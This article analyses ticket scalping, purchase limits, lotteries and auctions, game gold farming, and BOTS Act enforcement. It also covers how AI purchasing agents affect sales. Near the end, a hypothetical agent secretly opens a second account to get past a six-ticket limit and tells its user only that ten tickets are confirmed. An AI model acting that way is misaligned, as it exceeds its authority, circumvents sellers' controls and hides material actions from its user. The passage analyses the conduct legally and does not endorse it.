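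Cloudflare suggests that AI companies could do the checking for agents, since a company that handed out too many credentials would lose the trust of the sites that accept them. But AI companies also want to sign up as many users as possible. In the Cambridge data, Meta was among the platforms with the cheapest verifications, at a worldwide average of $0.08. If a scalper needed only a phone code to open another Muse account, credentials for Muse users would hardly restrain him. And if each operator gave its users a separate allowance, a fan with agents from three operators could buy 18 tickets.

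Proof-of-personhood schemes try to close this gap by giving each person exactly one credential. World ID, for example, uses a device that scans a person's irises to check that she has not enrolled before. Other schemes could rely on passports or on people vouching for one another. Cloudflare also used the word "personhood" when it announced PACT in June 2026, but even if a site has verified that a subscriber is human, she may have a second account elsewhere.

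Even a perfect scheme would not stop people from lending their credentials. Someone who doesn't want to see the concert loses nothing by letting a scalper buy six tickets in her name, and might do it for $50. The scalper could pay 100 such people a total of $5,000 and still make $55,000. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) predicts that brokers will sell personhood much as they now sell access to home internet connections. The market in phone codes makes this forecast believable. Recruiting 100 people is at least slower than buying 100 codes, and any of the recruits might report the scalper. Personhood checks would therefore make large attacks harder but not unprofitable.

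Software could make lending easier, because the owner could send her credential to a broker's agent over the internet and keep her phone. The prepaid design stops two people from using one credential at once, but it cannot detect that the owner has passed it to someone else. Tying the credential to a particular device would help, but it would exclude more people.

Cloudflare itself warns about such exclusions. A system that requires a device to prove what software it runs shuts out people with older devices, and one that requires an Apple or Google account shuts out people who have neither. Iris scans exclude anyone who lives far from a scanner or does not want to hand over biometric data. The website rud.is predicts that the exclusion will grow gradually. At first, a token only lets its holder skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, each site treats people without them a little more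 suspiciously, until they can barely use the web, even though nobody decided to require tokens.

Mozilla's answer is a fallback that visitors could use if no Anchor has vouched for them. They could obtain a credential by solving a CAPTCHA or opening an account, as they do today. This keeps them from being shut out, but scalpers can use the same route, so they need only solve a CAPTCHA to get an identity. A ticket seller could instead offer a fallback that is hard to repeat, such as a visit to the box office with any document that shows the buyer's name.

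### Spending caps that users set

Purchase limits protect other customers from a buyer who takes too much. A user needs a similar limit on her own agent, because it might misread an instruction or be deceived by a fraudulent page.

The simplest way to cap an agent's spending is to state the limit in its instructions. Cloudflare built a demonstration agent to order a pizza and told it that the price should not be more than $20. The agent will probably comply, but nothing forces it to. A cap is firmer if someone other than the agent enforces it. If the user gives her agent a virtual card with a $20 limit, the bank will decline a $25 charge whatever the agent decides. A signed payment mandate can also enforce the cap if the shop or the card company checks it.

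A user needs a cap on total spending, such as $50 a week, as well as on each order, because an agent that thinks its first order failed may place it again. With only a $20 cap per order, it could order a $19 pizza ten times and spend $190. The user also needs a cap on quantity. Suppose she wants two tickets and allows up to $300, and her agent orders six at $50 each. The order is within her budget and the seller's limit of six, so only a cap on the number of tickets would stop it.

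Users with several agents face a small version of the problem a site has with people who use multiple identities. If a woman gives each of three agents a weekly cap of $200, together they can spend $600. Her bank could prevent this by applying one cap to her whole account.

A spending cap can also be too low. If a $145 ticket has an $8 fee and the cap is $150, the payment fails, and the ticket may be gone before the agent can ask the buyer for the extra $3. For a fast sale, the buyer could set a cap for the ticket and a separate allowance for fees.

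## Designing sales and game economies so that bots earn less

A scalper pays for software and extra accounts because goods cost less in the original sale than on resale sites. Sellers often create this gap on purpose. A band may charge $50 for a seat worth $200 so that loyal fans can afford it. In the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), the economist Eric Budish finds such low prices fairly easy to explain, but he is puzzled that sellers set them and then let the fastest reseller collect the difference.

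When goods are sold below the market price, first come, first served, buyers can't outbid each other, so they compete by ordering quickly and under several names. Bots are good at both. A seller can make bots less profitable by changing how it allocates the goods, what it charges, or whether buyers can resell at a profit.

### One sale under three rules

Suppose a theater sells 1,000 tickets at $50 each, with a limit of two per customer. A scalper can resell each ticket for $150 after fees. He has 200 accounts, which cost him $20 each, or $4,000 in total.

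In a race, the theater opens the sale at noon and serves whoever orders first. The scalper's software places an order from every account before most fans have chosen a seat. The scalper buys 400 tickets, makes $100 on each, and keeps $36,000 after paying for the accounts.

In a lottery, the theater takes entries for a week and draws 500 winners, who may buy two tickets each. If 9,800 fans enter and the scalper enters with 200 accounts, each entry has a 5% chance of winning. He can expect to win ten times and make $2,000 on 20 tickets, which is half of what the accounts cost him.

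The lottery works here only because accounts are expensive. A 5% chance of making $200 is worth $10, so any account that costs less than $10 is worth entering. If accounts cost $1 each, the scalper could enter 9,800 times, as many as all the fans combined, and expect to win half the tickets. His expected profit would be $40,200, more than he made in the race.

In an auction, people who would have bought from a scalper bid directly to the theater instead. The price rises to about $150, so the scalper has no margin, however many accounts he has. The theater takes in $150,000 instead of $50,000, and fans who hoped to pay $50 must pay three times as much or stay home.

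Many ticket sites use an online queue, which combines a lottery with a race. Everyone who arrives before the sale opens gets a random place in line, and later arrivals go to the back. Being a tenth of a second faster no longer helps, but a scalper can still open a thousand browser sessions to get a thousand places.

### Booking appointments in batches

Public offices can't easily use auctions, because they want to give rich and poor applicants the same access. Scalpers were booking free visa appointments at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai and selling them for up to $500. The German Foreign Office took the problem to a group of economists, and *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) proposed a solution.

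The consulates' booking system asked for names, but scalpers booked slots under invented ones. When they found a customer, they canceled the booking and instantly rebooked the slot in the customer's name. Hakimov and colleagues suggested collecting applications for a day and then drawing the winners at random. A canceled slot would go into the next day's draw, so a scalper could not pass it to his customer.

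A laboratory game tested the idea with 240 people in 40 groups. Each group had one scalper, up to five people seeking appointments, and four appointments per round. A scalper who entered the market paid 150 points and then set a price. Over 40 rounds, the groups switched between first-come, first-served booking and daily batches.

Once players had experienced both systems, 79% of scalpers entered the market when five people were racing for the four slots. With batches, 20.5% entered, scalpers lost money on average, and the seekers' payoffs nearly doubled. About 90% of the slots were filled under either system, so the batches did not waste appointments. Scalpers came back when the race was restored and left again when the batches returned, so they had not simply tired of the game.

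A batch system protects applicants only if the office checks identity at the appointment. Otherwise a scalper could flood the draw with fake applications and sell the appointments he won. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the system is therefore unlikely to work for concerts and big sports events, where checking everyone's identity is too burdensome.

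### A presale that became a race, and a lottery for established players

In November 2022, Ticketmaster rationed access to the presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, but then made the people it had let in compete for seats. About 3.5 million people registered. The company sent access codes to 1.5 million of them and put the rest on a waiting list. In past sales, about 40% of invited fans had bought tickets, at an average of three each. At those rates, the fans with codes would have bought 1.8 million tickets.

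When the sale opened, bots and people without codes also tried to get in. The site received 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak, and many fans waited for hours or lost tickets from their carts. Ticketmaster sold more than two million tickets that day and canceled the planned public sale. If Ticketmaster had chosen winners by lottery and reserved tickets for each of them, nobody would have had a reason to hurry.

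When Nintendo launched the Switch 2 console in 2025, it made the lottery on its Japanese online store harder to flood by restricting who could enter. Entrants had to have played Switch games for at least 50 hours by the end of February and to have paid for Nintendo's online service for at least a year. Nintendo announced these conditions in April, too late for scalpers to create accounts that met them.

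The store still received 2.2 million entries, far more than it had consoles. It is unclear how many winners resold theirs. The rule also shut out honest customers, such as a parent buying a child's first console. It would probably work less well a second time, because scalpers could open accounts a year ahead and have bots play the 50 hours.

### Auctions that worked and then disappeared

Ticketmaster introduced auctions in 2003 for a small number of the best seats at some concerts. The highest bidders got the best of these seats, and each winner paid what they had bid. *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (Bhave and Budish, 2017) compared the auction prices at 576 concerts in 2007 with eBay prices for tickets in the same rows.

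The average auction price was $274, and the tickets resold for only about $6 more after eBay's fees. Their average face value was $145, so a buyer at face value would have made $136 a ticket. The most experienced 1% of bidders still made $19 a ticket by reselling what they bought at auction. Resellers made about $41 a ticket when they sold more than 30 days before the concert and lost $24 when they sold later. Even a scalper who always sold early would therefore have made less than a third of the profit on face-value tickets.

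The auctions also roughly doubled performers' revenue from these seats. But when Bhave and Budish checked Ticketmaster's arena and stadium concerts in five big US cities in July 2017, they found no auctions. They suspect that fans prefer the convenience of a fixed price and that many people find ticket auctions distasteful. Sellers can also capture part of the gain by varying their fixed prices, as all 30 major league baseball teams do from game to game. Ticketmaster also has less reason to want auctions because it now runs a resale business that charges fees of 20% to 25%, or $56 to $70 on a ticket that resells for $280.

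Resale itself is less obviously harmful. If a fan who values her ticket at $60 sells it for $120 to someone who values it at $200, both are better off. *Resale and Rent-Seeking* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2014) estimates from rock concert sales data that resale increased the total value people got from the tickets by 5%. Transaction costs and the extra effort people made to get tickets in the original sale used up a third of this gain.

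*The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (2010), an earlier draft based on 56 concerts, found that resale prices averaged 41% above face value, but brokers lost money on 21% of the tickets they sold. Ordinary consumers made 46% of the resales. Only 5% of the tickets were resold. Ticketmaster's estimate for 2011 was 20%, so buyers may now waste more effort than Leslie and Sorensen measured.

### Tickets that nobody can resell at a profit

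Budish recommends that artists who want to keep prices low put names on tickets, as airlines do. Tickets for Miley Cyrus's 2007 tour cost at most $64 and sold out in about twelve minutes, and some then appeared on resale sites for more than $2,000. Her 2009 tour tied each ticket to a credit card that the buyer had to show at the venue.

Named tickets also prevent honest transfers. At the 2012 London Olympics, which restricted resale, sponsors often learned at the last minute that they could not attend, and whole blocks of seats stayed empty. A seller can avoid much of this by letting buyers return tickets or exchange them at face value.

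The Cure used a face-value exchange on much of its 2023 North American tour. Some scalpers responded by selling the logins to the accounts that held the tickets. Robert Smith, the band's singer, said about 7,000 tickets from 2,200 orders had been canceled because they came from fake accounts or had appeared on resale sites.

Governments can impose similar limits by law. Since 2021, Ireland has banned resale above face value for designated events and venues. The Australian state of Victoria allows a markup of up to 10% on tickets to events it has declared, according to the Victorian Government's *Buying and reselling tickets*. On the theater's $50 tickets, a 10% cap would limit a scalper's markup to $10 for each two-ticket account, half what the account cost him. On $300 tickets the limit would be $60, so a percentage cap protects cheap events better than expensive ones.

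The UK does not yet have a general cap on ticket resale prices. In November 2025, the government decided to ban resale above the original price plus unavoidable fees. The UK Government's *Ticketing Consultation and Call for Evidence* (2025) puts the saving at £37 for each resale ticket. On December 1, 2026, the government promised to introduce the bill within weeks. It had earlier committed only to publishing a draft in the current session of Parliament.

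The government also plans to cap resale sites' fees, so that sellers can't get around a price cap by charging a high service fee. The UK Government's *Government response to the consultation on the resale of live events tickets* (2025) adds that nobody may resell more tickets than the original seller allowed one person to buy. Resale sites will have to enforce the rules or risk fines of up to 10% of their global turnover. The UK Government's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026) extends these duties to social media companies, to keep sales from moving to places like Facebook groups.

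Resale companies argue that sales will simply move elsewhere. Bob Kupbens, the chief executive of StubHub International, told LBC that restrictions push fans toward sellers who offer them little protection. He has a point about protection, since Ireland's Department of Enterprise explained before the cap that the big resale sites guarantee a replacement or refund if a ticket never arrives, which a stranger on Facebook does not. Garriepy (2026) told Vermont lawmakers in *Ireland Fraud Case Study* that scammers can buy an old Facebook account for as little as $10.

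The evidence that caps increase fraud is weaker. LBC reports a ticket fraud rate of 13.6% for Ireland, nearly four times the UK's. City AM's *Ticket resale price cap will be a champagne supernova for fraudsters* attributes a similar comparison to the consultancy Bradshaw Advisory. Webb writes in *Secondary Price Caps & Figuring Out Fact Vs. Fiction* that StubHub International commissioned Bradshaw's report, and that Bradshaw disclosed this only after a complaint.

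The figure could be right despite the funding, but a difference between two countries does not show that the cap caused it. To show that, we would need to know how common ticket fraud was in Ireland before 2021. Webb, who campaigns for caps, says Irish banks told his group that the cap had probably reduced fraud, but he gives no numbers. Fraud is also a problem without a cap, as the consumer group Which? (2025) told the UK government.

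There is better evidence that sellers evade caps. An investigation in Victoria found a resale site hiding tickets' face value and bundling the tickets with hotel stays (The Junction, 2024). According to City AM's article, nobody in Ireland has been prosecuted for scalping under the cap. That would mean either that the big sites have obeyed the law or that nobody is enforcing it.

Even a cap that some sellers evade could hurt professional scalpers, because they depend on large sites. Webb cites the UK competition regulator's finding that the top tenth of sellers on the resale site Viagogo made more than 70% of its sales. Someone with 2,000 tickets to sell would struggle to find buyers one by one in Facebook groups.

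### Blocking gold transfers, and selling gold officially

Game publishers have tried both of Budish's remedies against gold farmers. Jagex, the publisher of RuneScape, began by making wealth hard to transfer. A farmer's delivery of gold looks like a large gift to a stranger, because the customer has paid for it outside the game.

In December 2007 and January 2008, Jagex blocked trades in which one side gave much more than the other. It also blocked less obvious ways to transfer wealth, such as losing a large bet on purpose or dying in combat so that a customer could pick up the dropped goods. A new central market kept prices within about 5% of an official guide price. Farmers could still collect gold with bots but had few ways to deliver it, and gold sales shrank. Players who used bots to train their own characters were unaffected, since they had nothing to deliver.

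The new rules also stopped honest players from giving a friend a valuable sword or selling a scarce item for much more than the guide price. Players lost the Wilderness too, where they had fought for one another's equipment. Jagex later let players lend items, which restored only a small part of what they had lost.

When Jagex asked players to vote on restoring free trade, 91% of the more than 1.2 million votes were in favor. Jagex ended the restrictions in February 2011, and gold farming bots soon returned in large numbers. That October, Jagex said it had banned about 1.5 million accounts in a single day. The timing suggests that the restrictions had kept the number of bots down.

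Other publishers let players buy gold legally. In World of Warcraft, a player can pay Blizzard $20 for a WoW Token and sell it for gold in the game's auction house. The buyer can exchange it for 30 days of playing time. The sale moves gold from one player to another without creating any. EVE Online has had a similar item called PLEX since 2008, and RuneScape added its version, bonds, in 2013.

Official sales limit what a gold farmer can charge. Suppose a player can buy a token for $20 and sell it for 200,000 gold, so that a dollar buys 10,000 gold. A farmer who used to charge $2 for 10,000 gold must now charge less than $1, because his customers risk a ban and token buyers do not. If one of his bots collects 50,000 gold a day and costs $4 a day to run, his daily profit from it falls from $6 to less than $1.

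A gold farmer may stay in business despite official sales, especially if he can cut his costs. He can even use the gold his bots earn to buy tokens that pay for their subscriptions. The effect of official sales on bots is also hard to measure, because publishers kept banning them. In June 2009, several months after EVE's PLEX token appeared, the game's publisher banned about 6,200 accounts. These were only around 2% of active accounts, but processor load per user fell by about 30% after the ban, so heavy botting had clearly survived the official sales.

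The result is mixed for honest players. They can pay for their subscriptions by playing if they have little money, or buy gold without dealing with criminals if they have little time. But players who earned their equipment over months now compete with people who bought theirs, much as fans with small budgets compete with richer fans in a ticket auction.

### When every buyer has an agent

If every fan uses an AI agent in a first-come, first-served sale, scalpers lose their main advantage over ordinary buyers. But the fans' agents then compete with one another, and when 100,000 orders arrive in the first second, the tickets may go to customers of the agent operator with the fastest servers or the most persistent software. An operator could charge extra for priority and collect some of the money that used to go to scalpers.

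Agents would also make sellers' forecasts less accurate, because they always turn up for a sale. If each of the 1.5 million people with access codes for the Eras Tour had sent an agent to buy three tickets, the agents would have tried to buy 4.5 million tickets instead of the 1.8 million that past sales suggested.

Lotteries have a different problem, because entering one through an agent takes no effort. Suppose 90,000 people who would never have filled in the theater's form let their agents enter, raising the number of entries from 10,000 to 100,000. Each fan's chance of winning drops from 5% to 0.5%, and about nine in ten winners are people who were only mildly interested. The lottery would be fair, but few tickets would go to the people who most want them.

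Leslie and Sorensen found in a 2010 draft that original sales allocated tickets far better than a random draw would have, because the people who valued the tickets most tried hardest to get them. Agents save fans that effort, but sellers can then no longer use it to tell keen fans from casual ones.

A seller could charge lottery winners automatically, which would discourage people from entering unless they were ready to pay. Alternatively, a ticketing company could give each customer ten lottery entries a month to divide among all its events. Keen fans could use all ten on one concert, which would favor them without favoring rich fans. Both rules need a reliable limit per person, since a scalper with 100 accounts would have 1,000 entries.

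Auctions don't need such a limit, and agents might make them fairer in one respect. Bhave and Budish found that inexperienced bidders occasionally made large mistakes, because winners paid what they bid and it was hard to judge how much to bid. A good agent could help a newcomer avoid overpaying, though it could not help a fan who has only $60 when the price is $150. The theater could auction its best 200 seats and sell the other 800 by lottery for $50 each, with names on the tickets. At $150 a seat, the auction would bring in $30,000, three times what those seats would earn at face value.

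Agents could also make resale much easier by listing spare tickets and searching every site for them. When Leslie and Sorensen simulated resale without transaction costs, the total value people got from tickets rose, but resellers gained more than the total increase, so others lost, concertgoers most of all. A price cap would limit what resellers could take. But if resale sites sold face-value tickets first come, first served, the fastest buyers would again get the bargains, so the sites would have to allocate returned tickets by lottery or waiting list.

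Agents may create new races to be first even where buyers have no reason to hurry. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents asked businesses' agents for offers on restaurant meals or contractors' services. Every AI model tested strongly favored the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which had the weakest preference in one setting, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

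Taking the first of several equally good offers does not hurt the user, but if agents also ignore better offers that come later, a business gains more by answering faster than by cutting its price. When search results listed 100 businesses instead of three, GPT-4o's customers did 4.3% worse and Claude Sonnet 4's did 65.4% worse. These were 2025 models in a simulated market, and newer ones may wait for better offers more often.

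The leading models had almost no preference for businesses at the top of a search list, which suggests that their bias comes from the order in which offers arrive. A marketplace could therefore hold all offers for, say, thirty seconds and then show them to the agent together. The Microsoft researchers did not test this change, but it removed the scalpers' speed advantage in the appointment experiment.

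## Enforcing laws against ticket and purchasing bots

Lotteries and named tickets make scalping less profitable, but many concerts still go on sale at a fixed price, with only a purchase limit to restrain resellers. In the United States and several other countries, a scalper who gets around that limit may be breaking the law.

### Wiseguy Tickets

In 2010, before any of these laws existed, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged four men who ran Wiseguy Tickets. They accused the men of buying about 1.5 million tickets over six years and making more than $25 million by reselling them. The company's software opened thousands of connections the moment a sale began and answered CAPTCHAs from a database of puzzles the company had solved beforehand.

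No federal law dealt specifically with ticket bots, so the prosecutors relied on older laws. They charged the men with wire fraud for using software to pose as many separate fans. They also brought charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorized access to computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the CFAA charges treated breaking a website's terms as a crime, which could put ordinary web users at risk too. Three of the men pleaded guilty before an appeals court could consider the objection, and the judge sentenced them to probation.

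### What the BOTS Act forbids

The BOTS Act, which became law in December 2016, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that a ticket issuer uses on its website to enforce its posted purchase limits or rules for ordering tickets. It also prohibits selling a ticket obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. A broker therefore can't avoid liability by paying other people to do the buying.

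The law covers only tickets to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The issuer can be the venue, the promoter, a sports team or a company that sells tickets for them, such as Ticketmaster. The issuer must have posted its purchase limit and must use some technology to enforce it, so a scalper who ignores a posted limit has not necessarily broken the law. The Act exempts people who use software to investigate violations, and researchers who look for flaws in ticket sites' defenses to improve computer security.

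The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents, but fans who miss out on tickets cannot sue under the Act. Violations carry no prison sentence. The maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025. To collect a penalty, the FTC must show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal or that the circumstances made this plain. It can get a court order to stop the conduct without proving either.

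### Ten years of cases

The FTC first used the Act in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. It accused them of using bots and hundreds of false accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. Some of the defendants had already promised New York State not to buy tickets with bots, according to two Justice Department complaints. The judgments came to more than $31 million, but the brokers said they could not afford that, and the FTC settled for $3.7 million.

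These were the only cases until President Trump ordered stricter enforcement in March 2025, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports. The FTC sued a Maryland broker, Key Investment Group, that August. In September it joined several states in suing Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, partly over tickets that brokers had bought beyond the purchase limits.

In July 2026, the FTC settled with Elite Events, a Georgia broker that also used the name Smart Scalpers. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes a business that relied on people. One owner emailed more than fifty employees and agents about a Tate McRae concert, telling them to "buy all we can" and to use a new account, card number and email address if they had already bought tickets. The company bought 409 tickets through at least 55 accounts, at $50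 to $75 each, and resold them for about $120 to $200.

The government filed the largest case so far on October 15, 2026, against REPS & Company, a San Diego broker. Giacomazzo (2026), in *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*, reports that the company allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on tickets to at least 83,500 events. It employed workers in the Philippines and gave them a guide called the "Error Bible" for getting past Ticketmaster's restrictions.

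| Defendant | Tickets | Alleged gain | Judgment | Amount to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three New York brokers (2021) | Over 150,000 | Millions in revenue | Over $31 million | $3.7 million |
| Key Investment Group (2025) | 379,776 in 14 months | $5.7 million above cost, on 321,286 tickets | Undecided at the April 2026 ruling | |
| Live Nation and Ticketmaster (2025) | Bought by many brokers | Fees on sale and resale | Pending | |
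| Elite Events (2026) | 86,869, at events where it exceeded the limit | Over $3.5 million in profit | $10.758 million | $300,000 |
| REPS & Company (2026) | 18.5 million | At least $120.8 million in profit | Pending | |

Elite Events will pay less than 9% of its profit. If REPS settled for the same share, it would pay about $10 million and keep $110 million. In the cases that have ended, brokers have agreed to pay about $4 million in total since 2016. Shearer (2026) estimates in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* that brokers' markups and ticket platforms' fees add more than $11 billion a year to what Americans pay, though much of that comes from legal resale and fees.

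The settlements are small mainly because the brokers had too little money left. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), Elite Events and its owners will owe the remaining $10.458 million if a court finds that they misstated their finances. The purchases in that case began in 2022, four years before the settlement. A broker who expects to be sued that late has time to spend the proceeds, so faster cases might deter scalpers more than higher maximum penalties would.

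The order also bars the owners from using automated software at any point in buying a ticket, paying for help with CAPTCHAs, or asking anyone else to buy tickets for them. Read literally, the order would stop either owner from using an AI agent to buy a single seat for himself. The BOTS Act imposes no such ban on the general public.

### Forty-nine accounts and one buyer

Key Investment Group's case tests whether the Act applies to a broker that says it used no bots. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, where the limit was six per person. That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit even though together they bought more than 45 times what one person was allowed.

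The tickets brought in $119,227 more than they cost, or about $437 each, so an account that bought six was worth about $2,620 to Key Investment Group. According to the FTC, the company put up flyers in Baltimore offering strangers $5 to open an account and another $5 to $20 each time they received a presale code. At those prices, a limit per account could hardly restrain the company. It obtained more than 13,000 accounts in just over three years, and used devices holding dozens of SIM cards to collect the verification codes Ticketmaster texted.

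Most of its purchases were far less profitable. Across 3,261 live performances, the company resold tickets for an average of $18 more than it paid, before other expenses. Swift's concerts made up less than 1% of those tickets but more than a fifth of the gain.

For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a four-ticket limit, 277 accounts bought 1,530 tickets. Even at four tickets per account, they could have bought only 1,108, so at least 422 tickets exceeded the limit. The company made less than $14 on each ticket, which suggests that it sometimes bought in bulk before it knew how well the tickets would resell.

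In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Key Investment Group argued that Congress had meant the BOTS Act to stop bots. According to Pollstar's *Judge Says FTC BOTS Act Case Against Reseller Can Proceed*, the company's position was that human buyers had used digital tools. The company also argued that Ticketmaster knew what brokers were doing and did not really enforce its limits.

An email exchange attached to the FTC's complaint partly supports that second argument. In February 2024, the company told Ticketmaster that it had used several accounts to buy 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert, although the limit was six. A support agent replied that the limit applied to each account and that using different accounts and cards was within the guidelines. But Ticketmaster's published policy barred people from using several accounts to exceed a limit. The company also wrote under a false name.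 It already knew of the FTC's investigation by then, so it could not have relied on the reply when it made its earlier purchases.

Judge George Russell refused to dismiss the FTC's suit in April 2026. He wrote that the Act "unambiguously applies to 'any person'" and that its text never uses the word "bot" (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). He noted that people working together could do the same harm as bots. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped write the law, had told the court that she never meant it to cover only bots. Russell also found the law clear enough for brokers who don't use bots to understand.

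The judge had to assume at this early stage that the FTC's allegations were true. He held that the Act applies no matter how strictly a ticket issuer enforces its rules, but did not yet decide whether Ticketmaster had condoned the purchases. The FTC still has to prove that the company that bought the tickets circumvented a technological measure. That may be easier to show for the disguised network addresses and the SIM cards than for the accounts alone, because Ticketmaster set up its address checks and text codes to catch repeat buyers.

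Key Investment Group had sued the FTC first, in a separate suit filed in July 2025, asking the court to declare the Act unconstitutionally vague for resellers who use no bots. It called its practices standard in the industry, according to Pollstar's *Secondary Seller Sues FTC To Stop BOTS Act Enforcement* (2025). Judge Russell let this suit continue too, as The Daily Record's *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case* (2026) reports. He decided only that the FTC's suit did not prevent the company from seeking its own ruling, not that the company was right. In May, the FTC asked him to reconsider, saying that he had overlooked its main argument for dismissal, according to Law360's *Key Investment Group LLC et al v. Ferguson et al* and its coverage of the FTC's case.

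### Why a ticket seller may tolerate brokers

The BOTS Act protects whatever limits the ticket seller chooses to enforce, and a seller that also runs a resale site can profit when brokers exceed them. For example, if a fan buys a $100 ticket with a $15 fee and goes to the concert, the ticket company earns $15. If a broker buys that ticket and resells it for $200 on the company's resale site, where fees total 25%, the company earns another $50, for a total of $65.

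The FTC says Ticketmaster profited in this way. TicketNews (2025) quotes an executive's written admission that Ticketmaster and Live Nation "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" when brokers exceed the limits. The FTC's complaint against Key Investment Group includes a 2018 Ticketmaster slide about five brokers who held 246,407 concert tickets through 6,345 accounts. In the slide, Ticketmaster estimated that filtering out these tickets could mean losing $7.7 million in sales and $959,000 in operating income, and warned of a "serious negative economic impact" if it moved to an eight-ticket limit across the board.

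The largest holder on the slide was Reps & Company, with 102,968 tickets and 1,074 accounts. The government sued it eight years later.

This is good evidence that Ticketmaster could identify large brokers and weighed the cost of acting against them. The slide does not show how much the cost influenced its decisions. A loss of $959,000 would have been small for a company whose parent took in more than $10 billion that year, though these five were not the only brokers.

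Sellers can also have better reasons for being lenient. Brokers buy early and bear the loss if demand is weak, which may suit a promoter with an arena to fill. Strict checks could also catch honest customers, such as roommates who share a billing address.

Live Nation denies that it misused the limits. In an October 2026 filing, its lawyers called the FTC's suit a "perversion" of the Act and said the agency was punishing Ticketmaster for abuse by scalpers (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). Congress wrote the Act to protect ticket sellers' controls, so enforcing it against a ticket seller is unusual. But the ban on selling improperly obtained tickets makes no exception for the companies that issued them. A judge had ruled in September that Ticketmaster must face the suit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*),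 and the case was still pending in late November.

If the FTC wins, ticket sellers that run resale sites will have a stronger reason to look for linked accounts among their resellers. Sellers without resale sites would be less affected because they sell each ticket only once.

### Bot laws in the UK, the EU and South Korea

The UK's Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018 make it a crime to use software to buy more tickets than the limit allows. Prosecutors must show that the buyer intended to exceed the limit and intended someone to gain financially. The software only has to help with some part of the purchase, so the law may still cover a broker whose staff type in the orders if a program supplies the accounts they use. A court in England can impose an unlimited fine.

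Older laws have led to heavier punishment in Britain. In 2020, a court in Leeds sent two ticket resellers to prison, one for four years and the other for two and a half, after a jury convicted them of fraudulent trading. They had used bots and many false identities to buy tickets before the 2018 regulations. Prosecutors won these sentences without a special bot law, but they had to prove dishonesty.

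Since May 2022, EU law has banned traders from reselling event tickets to consumers if they used automated means to get around purchase limits or other rules of sale. Key Investment Group's defense would be much stronger under this rule, because it makes automation part of the offense. A broker who has fifty people buy tickets by hand could argue that the rule doesn't apply to him, though he might be breaking other laws on unfair trading. The rule also doesn't cover a fan who uses an agent to buy tickets and keeps them.

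South Korea has gone furthest against game bots. Its Game Industry Promotion Act makes it a crime to distribute, or make for distribution, unauthorized programs intended to disrupt a game's normal operation. The maximum sentence is one year in prison or a fine of 10 million won (several thousand dollars). Running a business that trades game money obtained through abnormal play, including with bots, can bring up to five years in prison.

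These offenses cover people who supply bots and those who sell the gold, and largely leave players to the publisher, which can close their accounts. This division is sensible because one bot maker may have thousands of customers, but it is harder to apply to AI agents. If a player asks a general-purpose agent to gather gold overnight, the company that made the agent has supplied the tool, but it probably did not build the agent to disrupt games.

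In the United States, the BOTS Act still covers only event tickets. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a Stopping Grinch Bots Act, which would extend similar rules to goods such as toys and consoles. The FTC could then act against a scalper who buys 400 consoles through 200 accounts. But if lawmakers copied the BOTS Act's wording, the law might also apply to an agent that got past a shop's bot check to buy one pair of shoes. They could avoid this by requiring an intent to exceed a purchase limit for resale, as the UK regulations do for tickets.

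### Two agents buy concert tickets

Suppose a fan asks her agent for two tickets to a concert that limits each buyer to six. The agent waits in the online queue, chooses two seats and pays with her card. It has not exceeded the limit or evaded a check, so neither she nor the agent's operator has broken the BOTS Act, even though software made the purchase.

The answer is less certain if the site shows a CAPTCHA and the agent solves it. The Act protects measures that enforce posted ordering rules as well as purchase limits. If the seller posts a rule against automated orders and uses the CAPTCHA to enforce it, the FTC could argue that the agent circumvented a protected measure, even though it bought only two tickets. The fan's lawyer could reply that "order rules" means rules such as waiting one's turn, which the agent obeyed. The rulings in the FTC's cases do not settle this point, because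 the brokers in those cases exceeded purchase limits. The operator could avoid the problem by having the agent ask its user to solve the CAPTCHA.

Suppose another fan asks his agent for ten tickets to the same concert so that his relatives can sit together. The agent finds that the limit is six, so it opens a second account with a new email address and his work phone number and buys the other four tickets there. He never told it to do this and sees only a message that his ten tickets are confirmed.

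The agent has done on a small scale what the FTC accuses Key Investment Group of doing. Because an agent is not a legal person, a court would have to decide whether the user, the operator or both had circumvented the limit. In the dispute over Perplexity's Comet, a federal appeals court treated the user as the visitor when an agent visits a site. That case concerned unauthorized access, however, and a court might reason differently under the BOTS Act.

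The ban on circumvention does not mention knowledge, so the fan's ignorance might not prevent a court order against him. His ignorance would probably protect him from a penalty, unless the circumstances made the violation plain. If he had seen the limit and then received ten tickets, the FTC could argue that he should have wondered how he got them. An operator would find it harder to plead ignorance if its records showed that its agents had opened extra accounts before and it had done nothing.

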